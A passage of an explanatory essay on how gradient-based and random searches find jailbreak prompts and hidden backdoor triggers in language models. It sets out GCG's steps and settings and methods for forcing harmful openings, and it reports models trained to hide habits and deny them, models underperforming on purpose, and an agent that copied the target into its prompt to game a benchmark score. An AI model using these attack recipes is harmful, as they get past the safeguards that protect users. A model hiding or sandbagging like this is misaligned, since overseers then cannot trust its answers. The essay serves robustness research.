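The gradient correctly shows that the loss falls to the right of 0, but not where it starts rising again. A search that relies on the estimates moves from 0 to 3, where the loss is 4. The slope there is +4, which makes 0 look like the best choice, so the search moves back. It alternates between 0 and 3 forever and never tries token 1.

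For this loss, the error of the estimate equals the square of the distance moved, so the error is 1 for the first swap and 9 for the second. Moving by 0.007, the size of the pixel changes that fooled a photograph classifier, would give an error of 0.00005. The estimate is therefore much more reliable for images than for tokens.

### Letting the search mix tokens

One way around this, called continuous relaxation, is to search over blends of tokens and turn the result into text later. The list of zeros and a single 1 becomes a list of weights that add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token vectors. The weights can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent works.

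Rounding the blend to a single token can undo the search's progress. If the toy vocabulary contained only tokens 0 and 3, a blend of two-thirds token 0 and one-third token 3 would equal exactly 1 and have a loss of 0. Rounding to the token with the larger weight would return the search to token 0, where it started, with a loss of 1.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier attempts to deal with this. One of them, Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), keeps an adjustable score for every token at every position, adds random noise to the scores and converts them into weights. The lower the temperature setting, the closer each draw of the weights comes to a single token rather than a broad blend. GBDA adjusts the scores by gradient descent, then draws real tokens from them. However, a low temperature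 sharpens only the individual draws, and nothing in the procedure makes the scores themselves settle on one token, so the final draws can differ widely.

The other method, PEZ, keeps a freely moving vector but rounds it to the nearest token before each run of the model. It computes the gradient at the rounded token and uses it to update the unrounded vector. In the three-token example with a step size of 0.1, the vector moves from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.6 the nearest token is 1, where the slope is zero, so the search stops at the right answer. PEZ has done much worse on real language models, where each position has tens of thousands of possible tokens and each vector has thousands of numbers.

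Geisler and colleagues adapted projected gradient descent, which earlier researchers had used on images. Each round starts with a gradient step that changes the weights, so they may no longer add up to 1. A projection then replaces them with the nearest valid set by subtracting the same amount from each and setting any negative result to zero. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Many tokens end up with zero weight this way. A second projection limits how evenly the remaining weight can spread, which reduces the damage from rounding. The program then rounds to the token with the most weight at every position, runs the model on that real prompt and saves the best prompt so far.

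On one model, the two projections cut the options from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10. On another model, with 60 seconds per prompt, the method succeeded 87 percent of the time and GBDA 40 percent. The search still sometimes ran for many rounds before any rounded prompt improved on the best one so far. Geisler and colleagues conclude that good real prompts appear much harder to find than good blends.

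### Greedy coordinate gradient

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept to real tokens and used the gradient only to choose which swaps to test. They called this method greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Here is how it would make a model answer the question about the sky with "The sky is green".

1. Put 20 placeholder tokens, such as exclamation marks, after the question.
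2. Run the model forward and backward once to get the slope of the token-forcing loss for every vocabulary token at each of the 20 positions.
3. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the largest predicted drop in the loss. This makes a shortlist of 5,120 swaps.
4. Draw 512 swaps from the shortlist at random, run the model on each resulting prompt and compute its true loss.
5. Keep the prompt with the lowest true loss and return to step 2, typically for 500 rounds.

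In the toy case, if GCG's shortlist included both alternatives, GCG would compute their true losses, 0 for token 1 and 4 for token 3, and choose token 1. If the shortlist had room for only one token, it would contain only token 3. GCG takes the best candidate it has tested even if that candidate is worse than the current prompt, so it would move to token 3 and then back to token 0, just as it would without checking the true losses. The check protects against bad estimates only if the shortlist is long enough to include some good swaps.

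Most of the computation goes into these checks. Five hundred rounds with 512 candidates each require 256,000 forward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, the gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the total. A tester who has access to the gradient therefore has little reason not to use it, but this doesn't show that it helps.

GCG differs only slightly from an earlier method, AutoPrompt, which picks one position in the prompt in advance and runs all its tests there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per round. On the model Vicuna, GCG found prompts that produced the exact target string in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt and none for GBDA or PEZ. All four methods use gradients, so the large differences in their results must come from how they use the gradients.

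### Replacing the gradient with random numbers

The cleanest way to measure what the gradient adds is to run the same search with candidates chosen at random instead of by gradient. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison using an improved version of GCG on 50 requests to Meta's Llama 2, counting a success when the model produced the exact target text. After 1,000 rounds, the improved version succeeded on 94 percent of the requests with gradients and 78 percent with random candidates, a difference of eight requests. The original GCG, which also uses gradients, reached 56 percent.

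The biggest single improvement came from changing the target string rather than the search. Llama 2 nearly always starts its answers with a space, which the original target string left out. Allowing the space raised GCG's success rate from 56 to 76 percent, slightly more than the 16 points that gradients added to the improved version. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that gradients are "only moderately useful" for searches of this kind. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, likewise found little difference on Llama 2 between plain random local search, at 42 percent, and GCG, at 45 percent, when both could test the same number of prompts.

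The result of a comparison on a single old model could be due to chance. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) rebuilt many of the published methods in one software package and compared 14 of them on four newer models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each method searched for a 20-token string that minimized the token-forcing loss. There were 180 tasks, from 15 requests and three random starting points on each model. Each run could use at most 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as one standard GCG run. For each task, Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods from 1 (lowest loss) to 14, then averaged each method's ranks.

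| Method | Source of the shortlist | Candidates tested per round | Mean rank (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | gradient | 128 | 3 |
| MAC | gradient, averaged over rounds | 256 | 3.5 |
| GCG | gradient | 512 | 4.5 |
| RAL | random numbers | 32 | 5 |

HotFlip, which follows the gradient without checking the true loss, came last by a wide margin. GBDA and PEZ also did poorly. Sitawarin and colleagues designed PAL for models that a tester can only query, and took the gradient from a second model. Ben-Tov and Sharif had access to the weights, so they took the gradient from the target model. RAL is the same program with random numbers in place of the gradient.

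According to their statistical test, two methods differ reliably if their mean ranks are at least 1.48 apart. PAL and RAL are about 2 apart, which is evidence that the gradient helps. But PAL also tests 128 candidates per round, while RAL tests 32. Each round of RAL uses about a quarter as much of the budget, so RAL runs about four times as many rounds. A random search rarely draws a good swap, so 32 candidates may be too few, and part of PAL's lead may come from its larger batches. Running RAL with 128 candidates per round would show how much.

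GCG and RAL are only about half a rank apart, too close for 180 tasks to separate them. This doesn't prove they are equally good, but it does show that poor settings can hurt a search at least as much as choosing the shortlist at random. Each round of GCG uses as much computation as about sixteen rounds of RAL. PAL uses the same kind of gradient as GCG, with smaller batches and some changes to how it draws candidates, and it reliably beat GCG. A tester who has gradients but runs GCG with its standard settings therefore wastes much of their advantage.

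Mean ranks also don't show the size of each win, since a loss that is lower by 0.01 counts as much as one that is lower by 5. The order of the methods was fairly stable, with PAL first and HotFlip last at each of three smaller budgets, down to a thirtieth of the full one. Ben-Tov and Sharif also repeated the test on embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a vector so that a search engine can match it to queries. They used each method to try to move a passage's vector toward those of chosen queries. The top three methods, PAL, MAC and GCG, all used gradients.

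RAL still ranks candidates by the exact probability of the target string, which most users of a commercial model can't get because many public interfaces return only text. These experiments therefore measure what gradients add for a tester who already has the model's output probabilities. A tester who sees only finished answers has less information than RAL uses, because a prompt that raises the probability of "green" from 0.0001 to 0.001 would usually produce the same answer as before. Similarly, Thompson's early experiments on the chip failed because his score recorded only which side of a threshold the output was on.

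### How accurate the gradient has to be

If GCG needs only a shortlist with some good swaps on it, a rough gradient should work about as well as an exact one. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested this by removing the backward pass. They recorded exact gradients on a training set of prompts, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from activations in one of the model's middle layers. Their version of GCG uses the predicted gradient to choose the shortlist and still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep.

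They ran both versions on three models and two sets of requests that the models should refuse, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the version with exact gradients succeeded on 49 percent of the HarmBench requests and the version with predicted gradients on 51 percent. On Llama 2 the figures were 17 and 19 percent. None of the differences is large enough to matter. The version with predicted gradients also processed 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second, a larger speedup than the saved arithmetic would explain at GCG's usual settings.

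Predicted gradients did much worse without an exact check. Ciosek and colleagues also attacked the models by shifting the token vectors directly, without returning to real tokens, so the gradient alone determined each step. Ten steps of projected gradient descent on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded on 72 percent of the HarmBench requests with exact gradients and 19 percent with predicted ones. Small errors probably built up from step to step. In GCG, the exact check discards the worst results of a bad estimate in every round.

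This experiment can't show whether random candidates would also work, because its random baseline doesn't search. The baseline puts one random string after each request, without computing a loss or trying a second string. As expected, it did much worse than GCG on Qwen2.5-3B. To test the value of the gradient, the baseline would have to draw random swaps and keep the best by true loss, as RAL does.

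None of the 100 JailbreakBench requests succeeded on Qwen3-4B, a newer model, whether the search used exact gradients, predicted gradients or a single random string. The reported margin of error is also zero, because it was computed by resampling the observed results, which were all failures. A true success rate of up to about 3 percent could still give no successes in 100 attempts.

The result is weak evidence about how robust Qwen3-4B is, because the searches ran for only 25 rounds instead of the usual 500, and the same search on the same model succeeded on 5 percent of the HarmBench requests. It also provides no evidence about whether gradients help, since every method failed.

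### Targets with no meaning

The comparisons so far used targets that a model might plausibly say, such as the opening of a helpful answer. Many different prompts can make such a target likely, so a random search has a fair chance of finding one. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by using targets of ten random tokens, which have no meaning that a search could exploit. The whole prompt was 15 tokens long. The study compared 33 published methods on five models, each with a budget of 10¹⁷ operations.

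GCG's average loss was 4.43. Of the four methods the paper lists as gradient-free, the best averaged 10.51 and the other three ranged from 12.33 to 15.73. These figures appear to be averages per target token. If so, a typical target token had a probability of about 1 percent with GCG and about 0.003 percent with the best gradient-free method. The random local search that had nearly matched GCG on Llama 2 in the test by Nurlanov and colleagues averaged 13.01 here. On Llama 2 alone, its loss was 11.11 and GCG's was 4.15.

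Gradients therefore seem to matter more when good swaps are rare. A batch of 32 random swaps will usually contain a helpful one if one swap in twenty helps, but almost never if only one in ten thousand does. When helpful swaps are that rare, a shortlist even slightly better than chance greatly reduces the testing needed. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has measured how common helpful swaps are in the two kinds of task.

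The gap may also be smaller than it looks. RAL, the strongest gradient-free method in the comparison by Ben-Tov and Sharif, was not among the 33. Panfilov and colleagues removed parts of some methods that only made sense for the original tasks, and they caution that a low ranking doesn't make a method weak in general. The improved GCG from Sitawarin and colleagues did worse here than the original, at 6.83. Gradients didn't guarantee success either, since GBDA and PEZ both averaged about 11. Projected gradient descent, which Geisler and colleagues had reported as up to ten times faster than GCG, finished level with it at 4.44.

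*Claudini* mainly tested whether AI agents could write better search methods. Panfilov and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of the existing methods and a program that scored new ones. The agent ran 100 experiments, each time proposing a method, writing it, testing it and studying the result before starting again. Its best methods reached an average loss of 1.85 on new targets. For comparison, the researchers used a standard program to tune the settings of 25 existing methods, with 100 trials for each, and the best result was 2.51.

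The improvement varied by model. On Qwen2.5-7B, one of the agent's two best methods had a loss of 0.27, compared with 7.62 for GCG. On Llama 2, both did slightly worse than ordinary GCG. Llama 2 was one of the models the agent had used to develop its methods, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the result.

The Claude agent mostly combined published ideas and adjusted their settings. The method that did well on Qwen was built on a continuous relaxation, which begins with blends of many tokens and gradually forces each position toward a single one. The relaxation alone had a loss of 8.62 on Qwen. The agent changed how the method combines the losses of several parallel searches and rescaled the gradient in certain layers. When the same agent had only GCG and an internet connection instead of the full library, its loss on its practice targets got no lower than 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the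 library.

These results make any estimate of how much gradients add less certain. If 100 experiments that mostly recombined known parts can cut GCG's average loss by more than half, the standard methods were far from the best use of the gradient. The agent did not put similar effort into improving a random search such as RAL, which might improve just as much.

Another agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, noticed within eight attempts that a 10-token target fits inside a 15-token prompt, and it started its search from a prompt that already contained the target. Language models readily repeat text from their prompts, so the loss on new targets fell to 0.04, lower than any other agent achieved on that model. Panfilov and colleagues left this method out of the main comparison because they wanted better search algorithms rather than better starting points.

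The shortcut relied on understanding what the prompt was for and didn't need a gradient. People and language models can use the same kind of understanding to write whole prompts, but people work slowly, and a language model proposes only text it is already likely to generate.

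## Whether the search finds failures that ordinary testing misses

Gradient-based search clearly finds failures in image classifiers that ordinary testing misses. The digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked still classified about half of the images correctly under heavy random noise, but much smaller changes chosen using gradients reduced their accuracy to zero. A tester who had tried only random noise would have thought the classifiers fairly robust. Carlini's talk shows that newer networks still have this weakness.

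Gradient search is harder to judge on language models. Nobody knows how many failures a given model has, so the failures a search finds don't show what share it missed. The realistic alternative to gradient search is also much stronger than random noise, because people are good at writing awkward prompts. The informative studies either compare how long different search methods take or use known failures.

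### Contractors with and without a tool

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, ran an early timed comparison on text, which Ziegler, Nix and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). A language model generated a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of a story. A second network, the classifier, rejected the new sentence if it seemed to describe a new injury, including illness or death. A failure was a sentence that described such an injury but that the classifier accepted. The researchers chose injuries because contractors without special training could recognize them.

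Ziegler and colleagues set the classifier to be strict, so it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. In a test on 100,033 random story snippets, the first version of the classifier missed two of the 2,447 that contained injuries. They estimate that about 3 in 100,000 of the sentences that the classifier let through would describe an injury.

Contractors then tried to break the classifier by rewriting snippets until it accepted one that still described an injury. Each success took 20 minutes by hand and 13 minutes with a special editing tool. A tester who only sampled sentences would have to read about 33,000 to find one failure, which would take 93 hours at ten seconds each. Rewriting was therefore hundreds of times faster than sampling, and the tool made it about 1.5 times faster again. Part of the advantage over sampling comes from letting contractors write sentences that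 the story model would hardly ever produce.

The tool used gradients in only one of its two features. It highlighted the words where the gradient of the classifier's score was largest. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool offered replacements that a separate language model predicted would fit, sorted by how much each one lowered the score. The sorting needed only the classifier's output. Ziegler and colleagues didn't time the two features separately, so nobody can tell how much of the seven minutes saved was due to the gradient.

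The researchers then ran three rounds of adversarial training. They added 1,492 failures and near-failures that contractors had written by hand, 12,514 paraphrases by GPT-3 and 4,904 rewrites made with the tool, and removed as many ordinary snippets to keep the training set the same size. The final classifier took about twice as long to break.

| Classifier | Minutes per failure by hand (95% interval) | Minutes with the tool (95% interval) |
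|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 (16 to 24) | 13 (12 to 14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 (31 to 67) | 26 (24 to 29) |

Random testing did not detect this improvement. The final classifier also missed two of the 2,447 injuries, and its estimated failure rate of 2.2 in 100,000 was well within the margin of error of the earlier 3.0. The search revealed a difference between two classifiers that looked the same after 100,000 random tests.

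The times depend heavily on who is searching. Most of the failures the contractors found were mild, with an injury that the text only implied, so the 26 minutes is the time a contractor needs to find a borderline case. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* also reports that one of the researchers, using the same tool, took about an hour to find a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly.

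The researchers also tried to replace the contractors with a language model, rewarding it for writing snippets that two classifiers disagreed on. It often produced false alarms instead of missed injuries, and its snippets were too similar. The attempt used 2022 models and might well work better today. The classifier was also small, at 304 million parameters, so the study is better evidence about how to compare searches than about how robust a current model would be.

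### Searching for the prompt and the answer together

Gradient searches that minimize the token-forcing loss need a fixed target, but a tester may know only what kind of failure to look for. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, introduced a method called ARCA that searches for a prompt x and an output o at the same time. It looks for the pair that maximizes

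φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

The first term, φ, measures how well the pair fits the tester's description of the failure. If the tester is looking for French prompts that the model continues in English, for instance, φ is high when the prompt's words look French and the output's words look English. The second term measures how likely the model is to give that output. Without it, the search could return any French phrase with any English one. The constant λ sets the second term's weight.

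ARCA changes one token at a time, using an estimate to shortlist candidates and then checking them exactly. The usual gradient estimate fails for output tokens because it captures how a token affects the text that follows, but not how likely the model was to produce that token. For the last token, the estimate is zero. ARCA gets the missing probabilities for the whole vocabulary from a single forward pass.

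For the remaining part of the estimate, ARCA averages the gradients at several random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current one. In the earlier toy example, with tokens 0, 1 and 3 and a loss of (e − 1)², the slopes are −2, 0 and 4, which average about 0.67. The averaged estimate therefore ranks token 3, the worst choice, last, while the estimate using only the slope at token 0 ranked it first.

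In one experiment, Jones and colleagues looked for prompts that contained no part of a given US senator's name but that GPT-2 would complete with that name. The search method ARCA succeeded in 72 percent of attempts, AutoPrompt in 58 percent and GBDA in fewer than 5 percent. Some of the results exposed plain errors, such as GPT-2 completing "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas.

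The gap was wider when the search also had to choose the output. ARCA regularly found harmless-looking prompts that led to toxic text, and it also found French and German fragments that GPT-2 continued in English. AutoPrompt found neither kind. Most of these prompts are strings of loosely related words that a tester would be unlikely to type. But AutoPrompt and GBDA also use gradients, so the success rates don't show how many of the same failures people or random mutation would have found.

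Jones and colleagues also had trouble interpreting unsuccessful searches. When the target was a specific toxic phrase of three tokens, every method failed more often than it succeeded, but some phrases may have no prompt that works. They therefore recalculated the success rates using only phrases for which at least one run of any method had succeeded. On GPT-2, the recalculated rates were 58 percent for ARCA, 29 percent for AutoPrompt and 4 percent for GBDA. This calculation leaves out any phrase that has a working prompt which all three methods missed, so it probably overstates their success rates. Jones and colleagues say they did not solve the problem of proving that a model lacks a failure.

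### Cases with a known answer

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured what such searches miss. They had used ARCA and GBDA to try to make Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic language, produce toxic words. ARCA succeeded at most 8 percent of the time and GBDA 1 percent. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak, they built test cases for which they already knew a solution.

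Carlini and colleagues began with short pieces of text from Wikipedia. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always continues with "Obama". They put up to a million different token sequences in front of each piece and recorded the next token each time. Occasionally the added text changes the result. If "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. They took the rarest next token as the target, and each search had to find a sequence that produced it. The searches could change 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, depending on the case.

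Since brute force had already solved every case, a perfect search would have scored 100 percent. ARCA solved 11.1 percent and GBDA 3.1 percent. With ten times as many tokens, they reached 30.6 and 9.5 percent.

Carlini and colleagues set the rarity of the targets at one in a million. If one random sequence in a million works, then 256,000 random guesses, the number of forward passes in a standard GCG run, would solve about 23 percent of the cases. That is twice ARCA's score at the original length. The comparison is rough because it ignores ARCA's own budget, but it suggests that gradients contributed very little on this task.

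A second experiment confirmed that the text searches had been too weak. Some chat models also accept images, which a separate network converts into vectors and passes to the language model along with the text. Carlini and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on the pixels and produced the toxic target every time, on all four model versions they tried. Two of these, both called Mini GPT-4, contain Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so Vicuna already had the weakness that the text searches had mostly failed to find. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would succeed too. GCG, published the following month, succeeded on Vicuna in most cases, although with different targets.

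### When the gradient carries no information

A search can also miss nearby failure inputs because the gradient is useless, a problem researchers call obfuscated gradients. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees the image. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, and it still becomes 0.5 if the attack raises it to 0.53. The slope of the score with respect to that pixel is therefore zero. Projected gradient descent has no direction to follow, so it leaves the image unchanged, and the tester records perfect resistance.

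If the attack can change each pixel by up to 0.10, it could raise this one to 0.56, which the defense would round to 0.6. Enough changes of this kind can still produce a wrong label. The defense has removed the gradient that leads the search to the failures, but most of the failures remain. Defenses that add randomness can have a similar effect, because the gradient changes direction from run to run.

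Testers can often get around defenses that obscure the gradient. If a defense rounds the pixels, they round as usual on the forward pass but treat the rounding step as having a slope of 1 on the backward pass. PEZ uses the same trick on tokens. If a defense is random, testers can average the gradient over many runs.

Two checks can expose a misleading result. If a search without gradients finds more failures than one that uses them, the gradient is probably uninformative. Testers can also raise the limit on how much each pixel may change. With no limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy should fall to zero, and if it stays high, the search isn't working.

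### Recovering planted triggers

Researchers can also create known failures by training a model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests Quito. But in part of the training data, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes first, and the model learns to agree with the suggestion. The trained model still gets about 88 percent of ordinary questions right, as it would have without the tampering, so an ordinary test would show nothing unusual. After the phrase, however, it agrees with almost any wrong suggestion.

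A gradient search for the phrase needs a score to optimize, and *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a tester has to know the hidden behavior to write one. For example, a tester would think to use "The answer is Quito" as the target only if they already suspected that the model sometimes agrees with wrong suggestions.

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, gave contestants this information. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analyzes its results for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The organizers had trained the model to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten different triggers. Contestants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

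The organizers gave each entry two scores from 0 to 1. One measured how closely the model's output on the contestant's string matched the target. The other measured how closely the contestant's strings resembled the planted triggers.

| Method | Produces the target | Resembles the planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, as run by the winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
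| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| Randomly sampled sentences | not given | 0.14 to 0.17 |

The first score works as a known-answer test for GCG, because every target had ten prompts known to produce it. The winning team's version passed almost perfectly, but the published code found almost none of the answers. One team found that a search went much faster if it started from the trigger for another target, even an apparently unrelated one. The task was easier than Carlini's in one respect, because the organizers had trained the model to produce the exact target strings.

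Gradients weren't necessary for a high score. Maloyan and colleagues report that most contestants scored close to 1, and that even simple evolutionary searches could force the target outputs. This fits the earlier finding that random candidates do fairly well when many different prompts work.

Nobody recovered the planted triggers. The winning score of 0.167 was no better than the score for random sentences similar to the example triggers, which share a few words with the real triggers by chance. The searches may have failed because they were guided only by how reliably a string produced the target output. When contestants started a search at a planted trigger, it often moved to another string that produced the target more reliably. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeats experiments from the challenge, casts doubt on whether existing methods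 of this kind are suitable for reliable audits.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger study, *ToxScreen*. They trained roughly 800 models with planted triggers, using six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tester has the weights and knows which kind of misbehavior to look for, but doesn't have the training data or an untampered copy of the model. Three gradient-based searches, including GCG, never recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found strings that made the model misbehave for reasons unrelated to the trigger, as similar strings do in untampered models.

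Testing each candidate directly did better. Hughes and colleagues started with a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and counted how often the model misbehaved. The trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

The test was much easier because the list already contained the trigger and the tester knew where in the prompt to insert it. A tester could search for a one-token trigger without such a list by trying every token in the vocabulary. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token triggers, and each would need its own set of prompts.

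Ranking first was not always informative either. In one of the Qwen models, 97 percent of the random tokens caused the same misbehavior as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues reduced such false alarms with a measure that does use gradients, tracking how strongly changes to the input affect the gradient of the model's refusal score with respect to its weights. Planted triggers tended to lower this measure, while most of the other successful strings did not, so gradients were more useful for sorting the candidates than for finding them.

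Sometimes a tester doesn't need the exact trigger. One model learned to misbehave in response to phrases about Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, up to 97 percent of the time. In other cases, even the general topic is hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method that has a model generate text from nothing, in the hope that it will repeat some of its tampered training data. Only one of 512 samples related to the hidden behavior, which concerned Harry Potter, and that sample would not have triggered it.

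### Audits for hidden behavior

Triggers are a narrow kind of hidden behavior, and an auditor may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for the harder task of finding hidden behavior without that knowledge. The researchers trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 habits, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half of the models learned their habit from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit to its habit, using either a milder or a stronger method.

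The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, with or without one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden habit. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools needed no access to the tested model's internals. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers to the agent. The best tool gave the tested model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Another had the tested model write the user's next message and reached 53.2 percent. The third supplied the first words of the tested model's answer and reached 51.6 percent. None of the three techniques helped when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

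Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped only in some cases. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models given the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than without them. One tool, meant to make a model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

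Results varied a good deal from case to case. On one model, the agent found a habit of skepticism toward AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 of 16 with two of the tools that generate prompts. None of the tools that use activations helped it find the habit of flattering Anthropic researchers, but generating user messages revealed that habit in 15 of 16 attempts on one model, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

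None of the five tools searches for inputs by gradient, so the study does not test GCG's kind of search. It does show that access to a model's internals is not much use to an auditor who can't interpret the results. The agent had trouble even with simpler tools, and it never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where it could have. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such tools.

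In an audit that Marks and colleagues published in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded. In another audit, human teams without access to the models' internals could not identify which models were underperforming on purpose. Such a model gives wrong answers that look like ordinary mistakes, so an auditor who can't examine its internals has little evidence to work with.

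### Found failures and unsuccessful searches

Anyone with the model can rerun a failure input and confirm the failure, however the input was found. But a single failure doesn't show how often the model will fail in use, or that someone planted a trigger in it. The searches in *ToxScreen* found many real failures unrelated to the planted triggers.

If none of 100,000 random inputs causes a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, as long as real inputs resemble the test inputs. An unsuccessful gradient search gives no such limit on the failure rate, because it doesn't sample from the inputs that people will use.

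How much a tester learns from a search that finds nothing depends on how often the search finds failures that do exist. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a certain failure. If the search finds only 11 percent of such failures, as ARCA did in Carlini's test, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 47 percent. If the search found 90 percent of them, the same result would lower the chance to about 9 percent.

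Detection rates measured on planted failures may not apply to natural ones, and they vary even among planted ones. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across all tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 habits and differed only in how the researchers trained them. A developer who doesn't know how a bad habit might have entered a model can't tell which rate to use.

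## What counts as failure when outputs are open-ended

Testers have to define a failure before they can search for it, unless they planted a trigger themselves and already know what misbehavior to look for. An image classifier fails when its label is wrong, and Thompson's circuit fails when its output is 0 volts instead of 5. But a language model can answer a request for advice in countless ways, and nobody can list all the unacceptable ones in advance. A search therefore needs a measurable proxy for failure, and it may improve the proxy score without getting any closer to a real failure.

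Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that open-ended outputs have made attacks on language models harder to study than attacks on classifiers. "Harmful" output has no formal definition, and non-experts often can't tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. It is also unclear which inputs should count. Attacks on image classifiers limit how much the pixels can change, but text has no equivalent limit if the developer wants certain output never to appear. Without a limit, a prompt that asks the model to repeat an offensive sentence is a successful attack, although it reveals no new weakness. The agent in *Claudini* that copied the target string into its prompt took much the same shortcut.

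*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that a model can give many different answers to one prompt, so a tester has to judge the whole range rather than a single output. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. For example, some robustness benchmarks count copyright violations as security failures.

### Getting the opening without the behavior

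The usual stand-in is the token-forcing loss, which is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen string. The probability of an opening is a sum over every answer that starts with it:

p(opening | prompt) = Σ p(opening + continuation | prompt), summed over all continuations.

The probability of a target opening includes answers that later retract it. Suppose a tester wants a model to assert that the sky is green, and uses "The sky is green" as the target. With prompt A, the model begins this way 60 percent of the time, but in nine cases out of ten it continues with "is what you asked me to say, but it is blue". With prompt B, it begins this way only 20 percent of the time, but half of those answers are sincere. Prompt A therefore produces the real failure 6 percent of the time and prompt B 10 percent. A search that minimizes the loss would still choose A, with a loss of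 0.51, over B, with a loss of 1.61.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG with 50 harmful requests on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, and labeled 800 answers by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90 percent of the attacks on each model failed. Prompts with a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals, but also to more answers that stopped after the opening or drifted from the request, so the success rate hardly changed.

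Zhu and colleagues then wrote the target opening into the model's answer and let the model continue. This brings the loss to zero, the best any search could do. The success rate still did not rise much, so the main problem was the loss function and not the optimizer.

The standard opening was also hard to produce because it starts with "Sure", while Llama 3 usually starts with "Here". Zhu and colleagues picked new openings for each model that were easy to produce and tended to lead to full answers. These raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 16 to 70 percent. A tester using only the standard opening would have greatly overestimated how robust the model was. "Success" is still relative here, because none of the answers contained harmful information that people couldn't already find on the internet.

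### Counting refusals and rating answers

Many studies have counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared this check with OpenAI's GPT-4o's judgments of whether each answer was harmful. They ran GCG on three models, using requests from the standard collection AdvBench and requests for harmful code.

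| Model | Parameters | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, rated harmful | Code, no refusal phrase | Code, rated harmful |
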